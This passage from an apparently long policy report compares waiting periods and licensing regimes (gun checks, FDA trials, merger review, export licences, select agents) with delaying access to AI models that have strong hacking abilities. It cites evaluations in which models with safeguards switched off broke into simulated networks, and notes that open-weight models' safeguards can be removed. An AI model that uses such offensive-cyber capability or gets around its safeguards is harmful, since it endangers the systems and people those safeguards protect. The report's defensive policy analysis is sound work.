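States could also exempt people who already own guns, because making them wait does little to keep them from acting on an impulse. But dealers would need proof that a buyer already owns a gun, and federal law forbids using background checks to build a list of gun owners.

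### The dispute over the Second Amendment

Since 2022, American courts have judged gun laws in two steps. A court first asks whether the text of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to "keep and bear" arms, covers what the law restricts. If so, the government has to show that the law resembles restrictions from American history. Courts don't consider evidence that a law saves lives in either step.

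The appeals courts disagree about the first step. In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit ruled 2–1 that New Mexico's wait was likely unconstitutional. The majority considered getting a gun part of the right to keep one. The Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Gov. Lujan Grisham statement on court ruling against 7-day waiting period* (2025) quotes the dissenting judge's estimate that the law would probably save about 37 lives a year.

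*First Circuit Upholds 72 Hour Waiting Period Law* (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the First Circuit, which covers Maine, unanimously reached the opposite result. The court reasoned that buying a gun comes before keeping or carrying it, so the Second Amendment's text doesn't cover the purchase. *Second Amendment Roundup* objects that a state could then ban all gun sales. But the court left room to challenge "abusive" laws, and a total ban would presumably be one. The blog's other objection is harder to answer. Even though the Supreme Court has accepted some delays that come with a background check, it might not accept one for a buyer who has already passed.

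A lawyer for Colorado blurred this distinction in August 2026, when he defended the state's three-day wait by pointing out that federal law already allows three days for checks. But under federal law, a buyer who passes the check in two minutes doesn't have to wait. His opponent argued that cooling-off laws are much too recent to count as a tradition, since the first ones date from the 1990s.

Maine's 72-hour waiting period is now in force. A district judge blocked it in February 2025, but the First Circuit lifted the block. On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case without giving reasons, according to WGAN's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (2026). The Supreme Court has not decided whether the law is constitutional, and the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

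New Mexico's case took longer to affect most buyers. The Tenth Circuit (2025) refused in December to rehear it. In August 2026 a district judge ordered the state not to make the two named plaintiffs wait, but the state kept enforcing the law against everyone else. Gun-rights groups sued again on behalf of other buyers. In November the state agreed to a court order against enforcing the law, according to one group's announcement in JPFO's *New Mexico Agrees to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court*, reported on November 24 that a federal court had halted the waiting period.

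### Whether cooling off could work for AI access

Suppose a man loses his job on Friday and wants to break into his former employer's network that night. If an AI company makes new users wait three days for its hacking tools, he may have calmed down by Monday. This impulse argument applies best to someone acting alone.

A waiting period used to matter less for hacking than for guns, because an attack took skill and many hours of work, during which an angry person could change his mind. A model that carries out most of the attack by itself removes much of that delay. A few more days would add little in biology, because growing a pathogen still takes long laboratory work.

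The wait would not stop a user who already has access, just as a gun wait does little to stop someone with a pistol at home. It would also fail if a new user could turn to another company's model or download an open-weight one. In Arnold and Priestley's study, waiting periods worked best where the nearest state without one was at least 50 miles away, but an AI user can switch providers in minutes.

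A criminal group or foreign intelligence service can plan around any fixed delay by applying early. The Lewiston killer had his gun for 111 days before the attack, and an organised group could keep an approved account in reserve for longer. A delay would stop such a group only if the company used it to investigate the applicant and there was evidence to find. A delay can also give defenders time to repair their software, which helps even against patient attackers.

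Some honest users can't wait either. A hospital whose computers are under attack may need a model that night to find out how the intruder got in. An AI company could let the hospital skip a cooling-off delay more safely than a gun dealer could let a frightened buyer skip one, because the company can limit what the model does and withdraw access the next morning.

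## Drug trials, mergers, exports and dangerous pathogens

Several older American licensing systems also set deadlines for the reviewer, but the consequences of missing one differ a lot.

| What the applicant wants to do | Main deadline | If the authority hasn't answered |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new drug on people for the first time | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Complete a large merger | Usually 30 days | The companies may go ahead |
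| Export sensitive technology | 90 days | The exporter keeps waiting |
| Work with a dangerous pathogen | None that grants access | The scientist gets no access |

### Drug trials start unless the FDA objects

A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency clears the trial earlier or stops it with a *clinical hold*. The FDA doesn't usually send a letter of permission. WCG's *Can a protocol get IRB approval during the 30-day IND waiting period*, a guide from a company that reviews the ethics of trials, describes the practice as "no news is good news". The FDA does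 have to confirm the date of receipt in writing, so the company knows when the 30 days end.

If the FDA says nothing, the volunteers still have other protection, because an ethics board must also explicitly approve the trial.

The FDA can put a trial on hold because it looks too dangerous or because the application contains too little information to judge the danger. A reviewer who is worried but unsure can therefore keep the trial from starting, whereas an FBI examiner with the same doubts about a gun buyer can't block the sale for more than three business days.

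An FDA hold on a drug trial takes effect immediately. When the FDA was writing its rules, one commenter wanted holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals, unless the safety or rights of volunteers were at stake. In FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency defended its procedure by pointing out that reviewers have little time. If a hold had to wait for the appeals, a company could finish a short trial before the last appeal ended.

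FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999) confirmed a rule that requires the agency to reply within 30 days once a company has fully answered the concerns behind a hold. If the reply is late, the company still can't begin or resume the trial, which reverses the default that applies before a hold.

The default is also different for trials on patients who can't consent, for example because they arrive at a hospital unconscious. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids these trials without the FDA's written authorisation. It seems right to require an explicit decision when the people who bear the risk can't refuse it.

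### Each phase tests what the next one needs

Even after a successful application, the company first tests the drug on only a few people, usually 20 to 80. In this first phase, participants, often healthy volunteers, take increasing doses so that researchers can see how the body handles the drug and what side effects it has. Researchers use those results to choose doses for phase 2, in which they look for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. If it seems to, they compare its benefits and risks in several hundred to several thousand patients in phase 3.

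One application can cover several phases. The company sends the FDA a plan for each new trial but doesn't have to wait another 30 days, although the agency can impose a hold at any time. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval, however long it takes. The rule is therefore default-allow while researchers are watching a limited number of patients, and default-deny before the general public can buy the drug.

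The trials have to grow because a small one rarely reveals a rare harm. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ patients is

$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

which is about 5% for 50 patients and 95% for 3,000. An AI company that opens a hacking tool to 50 customers and sees no misuse has learned equally little about whether one customer in a thousand would misuse it. It may have learned even less, since sick patients usually tell their doctor, while criminals hide what they have done.

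The phases protect people only if researchers report harm promptly. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly told it about serious side effects in participants treated earlier in the trial. Prompt reports could have led the FDA to stop the trial before Gelsinger died. In January 2000, the FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials.

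### Mergers may close when the wait ends

Since 1976, companies have had to report most large mergers before completing them. The buyer and seller file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which agree on which of them will investigate if a deal raises concerns. The FTC and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* explains that the companies typically wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. During that time, the investigating agency can issue a *Second Request* for more information. Once both companies have substantially complied, the agency has another 30 days, or 10 for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales. The companies may then close the deal unless the agency acts.

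The extra 30 days start only after the companies hand over what the agency asked for, so they can't use up its time by answering slowly. In a gun check, however, the FBI's deadline keeps running while it waits for a court to answer.

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The agencies could have issued a Second Request in 1,944 of them and did so in 41, or 2.1%. The other 98% could close when the first waiting period ended, or sooner.

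Companies with a harmless deal can ask the agencies to end the first wait early. In fiscal 2016 the agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 such requests. They granted none of 780 in 2023 and 265 of 911 in 2025, so most of the companies that asked in those years had to wait the full period.

If the companies won't back down, the agency has to go to court to stop the deal. In August 2025, the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' plan to buy JenaValve, saying they were the only two companies with clinical trials under way for a particular heart device. A court later blocked the purchase while the case continued, and the companies dropped the deal. The FTC failed to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices. But the lawsuit had already prompted GTCR's side to sell part of a competing business, which the FTC counts as a better outcome for consumers.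 The companies could reasonably call the lawsuit a false positive, because they gave up part of a business over a case the FTC lost.

### Challenging a merger after it closes

Before 1976, companies often completed mergers before antitrust agencies could examine them properly. Even when an agency later proved that a merger was illegal, courts often wouldn't undo it. The waiting period lets the agencies act while the companies are still separate.

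Under the Clayton Act, an agency that took no action during a merger's waiting period can still sue later. The FTC examined Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it go ahead. In 2020 it sued the company, now called Meta, to undo the purchase. The FTC lost in November 2025, when a judge found that it had not proved that Meta held a monopoly. The agency was able to intervene late, but the companies had been one business for eight years by the time it sued, and the case took another five.

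The most common documented error is a missing filing. In fiscal 2025, the agencies received 31 "corrective" filings for deals that had already closed. The law allows penalties of up to $53,088 a day, but the agencies generally don't seek them if the company missed the filing by accident, has no earlier violations, and promptly corrects the mistake with an acceptable explanation. This leniency encourages companies to report mistakes the agencies might never have found.

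Deliberate errors are harder to catch, because the agency decides whether to investigate partly from documents the companies choose. The Justice Department accused Amedisys, a home health company, of falsely certifying that it had fully answered a request for documents about its $3.3 billion sale to UnitedHealth. The penalty was $1.1 million, about 0.03% of the price. In a pending case, the department alleges that the investment firm KKR altered and withheld documents in its merger filings. The maximum penalty in that case is over $650 million, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

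### Exports wait for a licence

Exporters need a licence to send many sensitive technologies abroad, at least to some destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, decides on applications together with other departments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* gives each step its own time limit, including those for settling a disagreement:

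| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS decides the application or refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Those departments recommend approval or refusal | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee settles any disagreement | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
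| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the period within which BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President. But this limit can exclude time spent waiting for the exporter to answer questions, for officials to check a foreign buyer, or for another government to give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.

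A department that wants to refuse a licence has to give reasons and cite the law. If it hasn't done so within 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection, so one department can't block an application by failing to respond. But if BIS itself misses the 90-day limit, the exporter still has no licence and can't export. Only the departments can escalate a disagreement, so the exporter can't move the application to the next step. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the law people usually use to ask a court to order a late agency to act.

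### How long exporters wait

BIS took an average of 62 days to process an export license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026). It processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20% fewer than its yearly average from 2019 to 2023. Warren is a political opponent of the officials she wrote to, but the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) gives the same two average processing times, taken from BIS annual reports.

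*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report by the Washington policy institute CSIS, found much longer waits in a survey of 31 technology exporters. Of the respondents, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. Industry associations distributed the survey, and about two-thirds of the firms were in the semiconductor industry. Firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, which would make waits look longer than they are. The official average may understate waits, because it presumably covers only applications that BIS has finished reviewing. An application that has been waiting for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it.

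Several respondents thought BIS was holding finished applications for China until its leaders decided on a policy. Firms that listed China as a main market reported a median review of 210 days, against 135 for the others, though the second group had only seven firms. Reviews for China may take longer because the risks are harder to judge. But if BIS is holding applications on purpose, it is in effect refusing them without giving the reasons that a formal refusal requires. Any default-deny rule carries this danger, and the applicant can't tell whether the reviewer is slow or is deliberately withholding a decision.

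More than half of the respondents had lost business because of the delays. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood, an expense smaller exporters may not be able to afford.

### Correcting mistakes in export control

The departments that review an application may not see everything that BIS knows. This is serious because the 30-day rule treats a department's silence as no objection, and a department that never saw the worrying part of a file has no reason to object. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that Commerce give the departments access to all relevant information and consult them before changing a licence's conditions, and Commerce agreed.

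Export controls can also fail before anyone applies for a licence. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment* describes another GAO finding, from October 2026. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, federal agencies sold apparent resellers surplus laboratory equipment that was under export controls because it could be used for harm. Even if the agencies knew who these buyers were, they had little control over who bought the equipment next.

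The Bureau of Industry and Security can punish an illegal export afterwards, but while a fine may deter other exporters, it doesn't bring the goods back. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts civil and criminal penalties in calendar 2025 at about $324 million.

A bill introduced in April 2026 may help exporters who are waiting for BIS decisions. It would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, require more reporting to Congress and order a GAO audit, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. BIS already has a 90-day limit, so a second one would do little unless missing it had consequences. The reports would probably help more. CSIS suggests a quarterly report or a live display of how long applications have been waiting, which would not reveal the applications' contents.

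Congress could also require automatic approval of the safest exports after 90 days. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) cites industry figures that chip licences for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Few of those shipments are likely to be dangerous, so automatic approval might do less harm than making every exporter wait. Someone could still resell the chips from an allied country, so BIS would have to be able to pause the 90-day limit for a suspicious buyer. Automatic approval would be much harder to defend for exports to China.

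### Laboratories and scientists need separate clearance

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax and the virus that causes African swine fever. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run the program together. A laboratory must register before possessing any of these materials, and each person who will have access needs a security risk assessment by the FBI.

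The assessment shares several grounds for refusal with a gun check, such as a felony conviction. But a scientist has to give fingerprints, which makes it much harder for the FBI to confuse her with someone else. The assessment also has no three-day rule, so she gets no access until the programme approves her.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that in 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 active personal assessments, and that it refused access to 18 people. An approval lasts at most three years. If about a third of the approved people apply for renewal each year, the programme makes roughly 3,000 decisions a year and refuses about 0.6% of them, half the FBI's long-run refusal rate for gun buyers. Laboratories presumably put forward few people they expect to fail.

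Renewal catches changes since the first check, such as a new conviction. The programme can also limit or withdraw a person's access at any time. It can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, which also lasts at most three years. Laboratories and scientists can appeal in writing.

A search for convictions won't identify a dangerous scientist with a clean record. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax. He died before he could be tried. Congress introduced the personal assessments in 2002, but Ivins would presumably have passed one.

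### Inspections, losses and forgotten vials

The Federal Select Agent Program made 196 inspections in 2024. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days, and it told laboratories about serious safety or security problems immediately. No organisation lost its registration in 2024, even temporarily, while two were following a plan to correct their failings. The programme seems to prefer correcting a laboratory's practices to closing it, which lets honest research continue.

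Laboratories must report a theft, loss or release immediately and send a full account within seven days. A release can be a small accident, such as a spill that exposes a worker. In 2024 laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside the laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) counted 158 reports of releases in 2020, one of which led to an illness. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that laboratories have become more careless, since the pandemic disrupted many of them in 2020 and they may also have become more willing to report small accidents.

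In one of the nine reported losses, the missing material later turned up. The other eight were record-keeping errors, such as destroying a vial without updating the inventory, and no material had gone missing. Such errors waste investigators' time but do little other harm.

The opposite mistake, a vial that exists but isn't in any inventory, is more dangerous. In 2014, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a CDC notice, says people have found regulated materials in unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003. The programme's inspectors can check an inventory against a freezer's contents only in laboratories they know about.

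### What a default-allow rule needs

A merger's first waiting period starts only when the filing is complete, so the agencies have the full period to examine it. A drug trial's 30-day waiting period starts when the FDA receives the application, but the agency can put the trial on hold if information is missing. Both systems give applicants a reason to submit complete paperwork the first time.

The authority can also pause the waiting period when it has doubts, which affects the kinds of cases that get through by default. FDA reviewers can put a trial on hold and merger officials can issue a Second Request, so the cases they leave alone are mostly ones that didn't worry them. In a gun check, by contrast, the cases still open after three days are the ones in which something suspicious came up. The published text of the 30-day review of AI models doesn't give officials the power to pause the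 review.

A busy authority could abuse the power to pause waiting periods by pausing all of them. Merger law guards against this by allowing only one Second Request period, which ends 30 days after the companies have complied. Drug companies have less protection, since a hold lasts until the FDA lifts it.

Finally, the authority can intervene after the deadline. This works best when the activity is still under way. The FDA can order doctors to stop giving a drug the same day, and an AI company can close an account just as fast if it notices the misuse. But the company can't take back an exploit that the user has already copied, just as BIS can't recall a chip from a foreign military laboratory.

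## How long a delay protects before other models catch up

An AI company that withholds a hacking model protects people only until someone else offers a similar one without the restrictions. If that takes four months, a one-year delay gives defenders a four-month head start, and for the other eight months it mostly keeps the model from honest users. The FDA, by contrast, can keep an unproven drug off the American market indefinitely.

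### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls this limited period an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During it, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models out of malicious hands indefinitely.

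Toner thinks indefinite restriction would fail because, although training the best model gets more expensive every year, matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper once someone has reached it. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a gaming chip in a laptop. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced models can watch a few huge data centres, but if it wants to stop anyone from getting a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

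Toner would rather use the time to make attacks less damaging, for example by helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security and by planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more such work to complement changes to what the models can do.

Delaying wide access lengthens the buffer by making it end later. Better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do also lengthen it, by letting it start earlier, and they place no burden on honest users. Toner favours both but doesn't promise that they will be enough. Infrastructure operators may take too long to change their practices, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes a model that is already public much better at hacking.

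It can be hard to say when a buffer has ended. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking abilities. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so in April the buffer ended only for attackers who could get around them. It ends for everyone once a comparable open-weight model is released, because users can remove that model's safeguards.

### How far behind open-weight models are

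Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models (those whose weights stay private) by four months on average. It compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and measured the lag as the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better.

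The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous because noisy scores make it easier to pass. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By best estimates alone, it was at least five months behind.

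Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests. The index also covers only models with enough public results, so it can miss models that companies withhold. Access restrictions are meant for such models, so four months is a cautious estimate for planning.

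General ability may also be a poor guide to hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability directly. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

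AISI trusts the network result less because it ran few such simulations. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because one step is too difficult or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underrated them. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 was catching up with closed models that predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps those two models made.

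In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the model's files by July 27, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. However, K3 averaged only 17 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the leading American models by July. In another test, models tried to exploit known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 did not reach the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20. The delay before a free equivalent was therefore less than four months for attackers who could accept one success in ten attempts, but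 longer for those who needed a reliable tool.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of Irregular's long hacking scenarios. Closed models first solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed, but the best closed models were still better at continuing a long operation after setbacks.

Most other estimates are longer. In April, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in general ability, although AISI put it only five months behind on short hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a newer estimate from Epoch for GLM-5.3.

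| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

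If AISI's range of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would be expected between August and November 2026. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Either way, defenders who got access late had a shorter head start. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June had already lost eight weeks, and the independent researchers who could apply from October may have had very little time left.

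### What a head start is worth

Suppose that attackers will get a comparable model after $t$ months, and that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every $h$ months. The share still exposed when the attackers get the model is

$$2^{-t/h}.$$

Two invented repair rates show how much depends on $h$:

| Head start | Half repaired every 2 months | Half repaired every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
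| 4 months | 25% exposed | 63% exposed |
| 7 months | 9% exposed | 45% exposed |

The faster repair rate gets down to 25% with a four-month head start. The slower rate would need 12 months, which is longer than any of the measured lags. In this model, tripling the repair rate helps as much as tripling the head start, and a company that withholds an AI model has little control over when its rivals catch up.

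The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that every system eventually gets repaired. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much people can clean up during months of private access, and what "will never get fixed". If a fifth of the systems are never repaired, perhaps because their manufacturer has closed, the exposed shares after four months rise to 40% and 70%. Even an endless delay would leave 20% exposed, so those systems need other protection, such as disconnection from the internet.

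### Publishing a repair and installing it

After a software company publishes a security fix, a hospital that uses the software stays vulnerable until it installs the fix. The hospital may want to test the fix first, or wait for a night when it can turn the system off. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The risk to systems without the fix can therefore go up on the day it comes out.

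The time before publication also uses up the head start. If it takes $p$ months to find a flaw, confirm it and publish a repair, owners have only $t-p$ months to install it, and the exposed share becomes

$$2^{-(t-p)/h}.$$

With a four-month head start and three months of preparation, 71% of systems remain exposed at the faster rate and 89% at the slower one. Three months is realistic for a slow case, since Anthropic normally allows maintainers 90 days.

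By late May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them from Anthropic's open-source scan. If the average report was then a month old, maintainers working at that pace would repair half of the remaining flaws about every four and a half months, which is between the two invented rates. If the average report was only two weeks old, they would repair half every two months or slightly longer. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, concludes that Mythos and other new models have made finding flaws much faster but haven't sped up repairs.

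These figures cover the publication of repairs but not how many users installed them, so they can't confirm either invented rate for the computers that attackers would target. Browsers that update themselves are presumably repaired faster than half every two months, and industrial equipment that a power station can rarely switch off may be repaired more slowly than half every six months. Software makers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many of their users still run a vulnerable version.

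Attackers with a capable model may need only hours to take over part of a protected network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built with many ordinary protections and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time but took 42.6 hours.

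The attack was easier in the test because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The test also doesn't show how soon real attackers exploit a newly published flaw, which depends on whether they notice it and think the target is worth attacking.

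Zero Energy also exposes a weakness in the head-start calculation, which treats the set of flaws as fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which its first customers got in late June, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, succeeded every time. The best available model improved that much in about ten weeks, less than even the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag. Defenders may still be installing patches for the flaws one model found when a newer model finds others. IAPS fears that defenders can't keep pace at all, because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work.

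### Proposals for using the time

*Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers match access to the strength of the model and the defender's situation. Developers would promote weaker hacking capabilities to everyone. For stronger ones, they would favour defenders who can keep the model secure and whose work protects many others. They would limit the most dangerous capabilities to a few users.

The report illustrates this with four schemes. One gives start-ups and security companies early access, perhaps with funding, to build products for critical infrastructure. Another lets many vetted researchers write exploits under monitoring to make open-source software safer. A third resembles Glasswing, with a small group of leading defenders trying out new capabilities together. In the most restrictive scheme, the owner of a powerful model, such as a government, keeps it and uses it to test other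 organisations' defences. This would suit a rural hospital, which could learn about its weaknesses without having to run or secure the model.

None of these schemes has an end date. Access can widen when a developer adds controls that make it safe to admit less experienced defenders. The report also suggests promoting a model widely once open-weight models match its abilities, since withholding it then achieves little. The lag measurements are useful for applying this condition, but a developer would need to check the particular capability. In the July tests, for example, Kimi K3 had matched Mythos Preview's ability to finish a simulated attack once, but not its reliability.

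A forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, would make Anthropic's one-off programme routine. The big AI companies and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations that gets new models first. Each member would regularly publish a report on whether it thought the model was safe yet. These reports would only be advice at first, but they would build a record of whose judgement was good. Later, governments could require approval from a large majority of the group, or keep the model restricted until bug reports fell to "a trickle". In the discussion below the post, its author puts the period of exclusive access at two to three months.

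The public record is the best part of this plan, since a member who approves a model that then causes serious harm would lose credibility. The bug-report condition is weaker because reports could fall once members have finished checking their own software, even if nobody has checked a small project outside the group. A fall in reports also doesn't mean that users have installed the fixes.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three levels that would apply to all kinds of AI. Anyone could use the learning level anonymously. Researchers and businesses on the exploration level would have to register and identify themselves as the models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use models on the frontier level, and developers couldn't publish those models' files. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each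 system to a level by its capability $C$, its autonomy $A$, the consequences of errors in its field $D$, and its intended use and safety record $S$. The strictest of the four determines the level:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}.$$

A fairly weak model could end up on the frontier level if, for example, it ran for long periods without supervision. Within a level, access widens when the developer shows that it keeps proper records, that the model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities, and that the model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. A developer that hasn't supplied this evidence gets the narrowest access or a stricter level. The regulator also considers past incidents.

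Access never widens just because time has passed, and good safety evidence can't outweigh a high capability score. This protects against a developer that simply waits for the restrictions to end. Toh and Jain expect some developers to publish powerful models regardless, but the rules don't cover what happens when an open-weight equivalent appears. A model could therefore stay restricted after attackers had a free substitute.

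### Honest users, alerted attackers and fixed dates

A commenter on the Glasswing Standard argues that checks on users mostly burden defenders. Attackers specialise in the work that companies restrict, so they have good reason to learn how to pass or get around a check, while a defender with many other duties may give up. On this view, most of the safety comes from fewer people using the model, and restriction also gives more power to already powerful organisations.

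The author replies that a few dozen organisations are easier to watch than the whole public, that companies can see what early users do with the model, and that the group could rotate. The commenter doubts that rotation would help, because the trusted candidates would probably be similar organisations with similar interests, and a few months is a large part of the time before the next model. CEPS (2026), a European policy institute, is more hopeful that a six-month lag could give time to prepare, but it also sees difficulty in deciding who counts as a defender.

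A delay hinders attackers as well as honest users as long as the models available without checks are clearly less capable. In July, an attacker who couldn't get past the companies' checks had to use a model that never took full control in the Chrome test. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, critics are right that a delay only inconveniences honest users. An attacker would then avoid the check and save money too. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against $85 with the older closed models.

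A company that announces a model it considers too dangerous to release also tells attackers what will soon be possible. They may search harder for similar flaws, try to steal the model, or hurry to attack before repairs arrive. But defenders can't use the adaptation buffer if nobody tells them it has started. AISI notes that April's jumps in hacking ability prompted international warnings to prepare. A general announcement helps a skilled attacker much less than the details of an unrepaired flaw, so a company can publish what kind of attack its model can carry out and keep individual flaws private until repairs are ready. This secrecy protects less once a repair comes out and reveals the flaw, which is another reason to install the repair quickly.

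If a company commits to releasing a model on a fixed date four months away, a quarter of vulnerable systems could still be exposed at the faster of the two repair rates above, and nearly two-thirds at the slower. The company could instead wait until repairs reach a target, such as three-quarters of the systems it knows about. But it would need installation figures from many software owners, and it might be tempted to keep extending the delay if exclusive access were profitable. A shared target also lacks the deadline that a fixed date gives busy organisations, so each can wait for the others to make repairs first.

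The company would avoid the main drawbacks of both rules by widening access when repairs reached the target or when an open-weight model matched the restricted capability, whichever came first. At the slower repair rate, reaching a target of three-quarters takes a year, so the open-weight model would probably come first. Honest defenders would then at least have the same tools as the attackers while repairing the rest.

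## Errors, records and appeals compared

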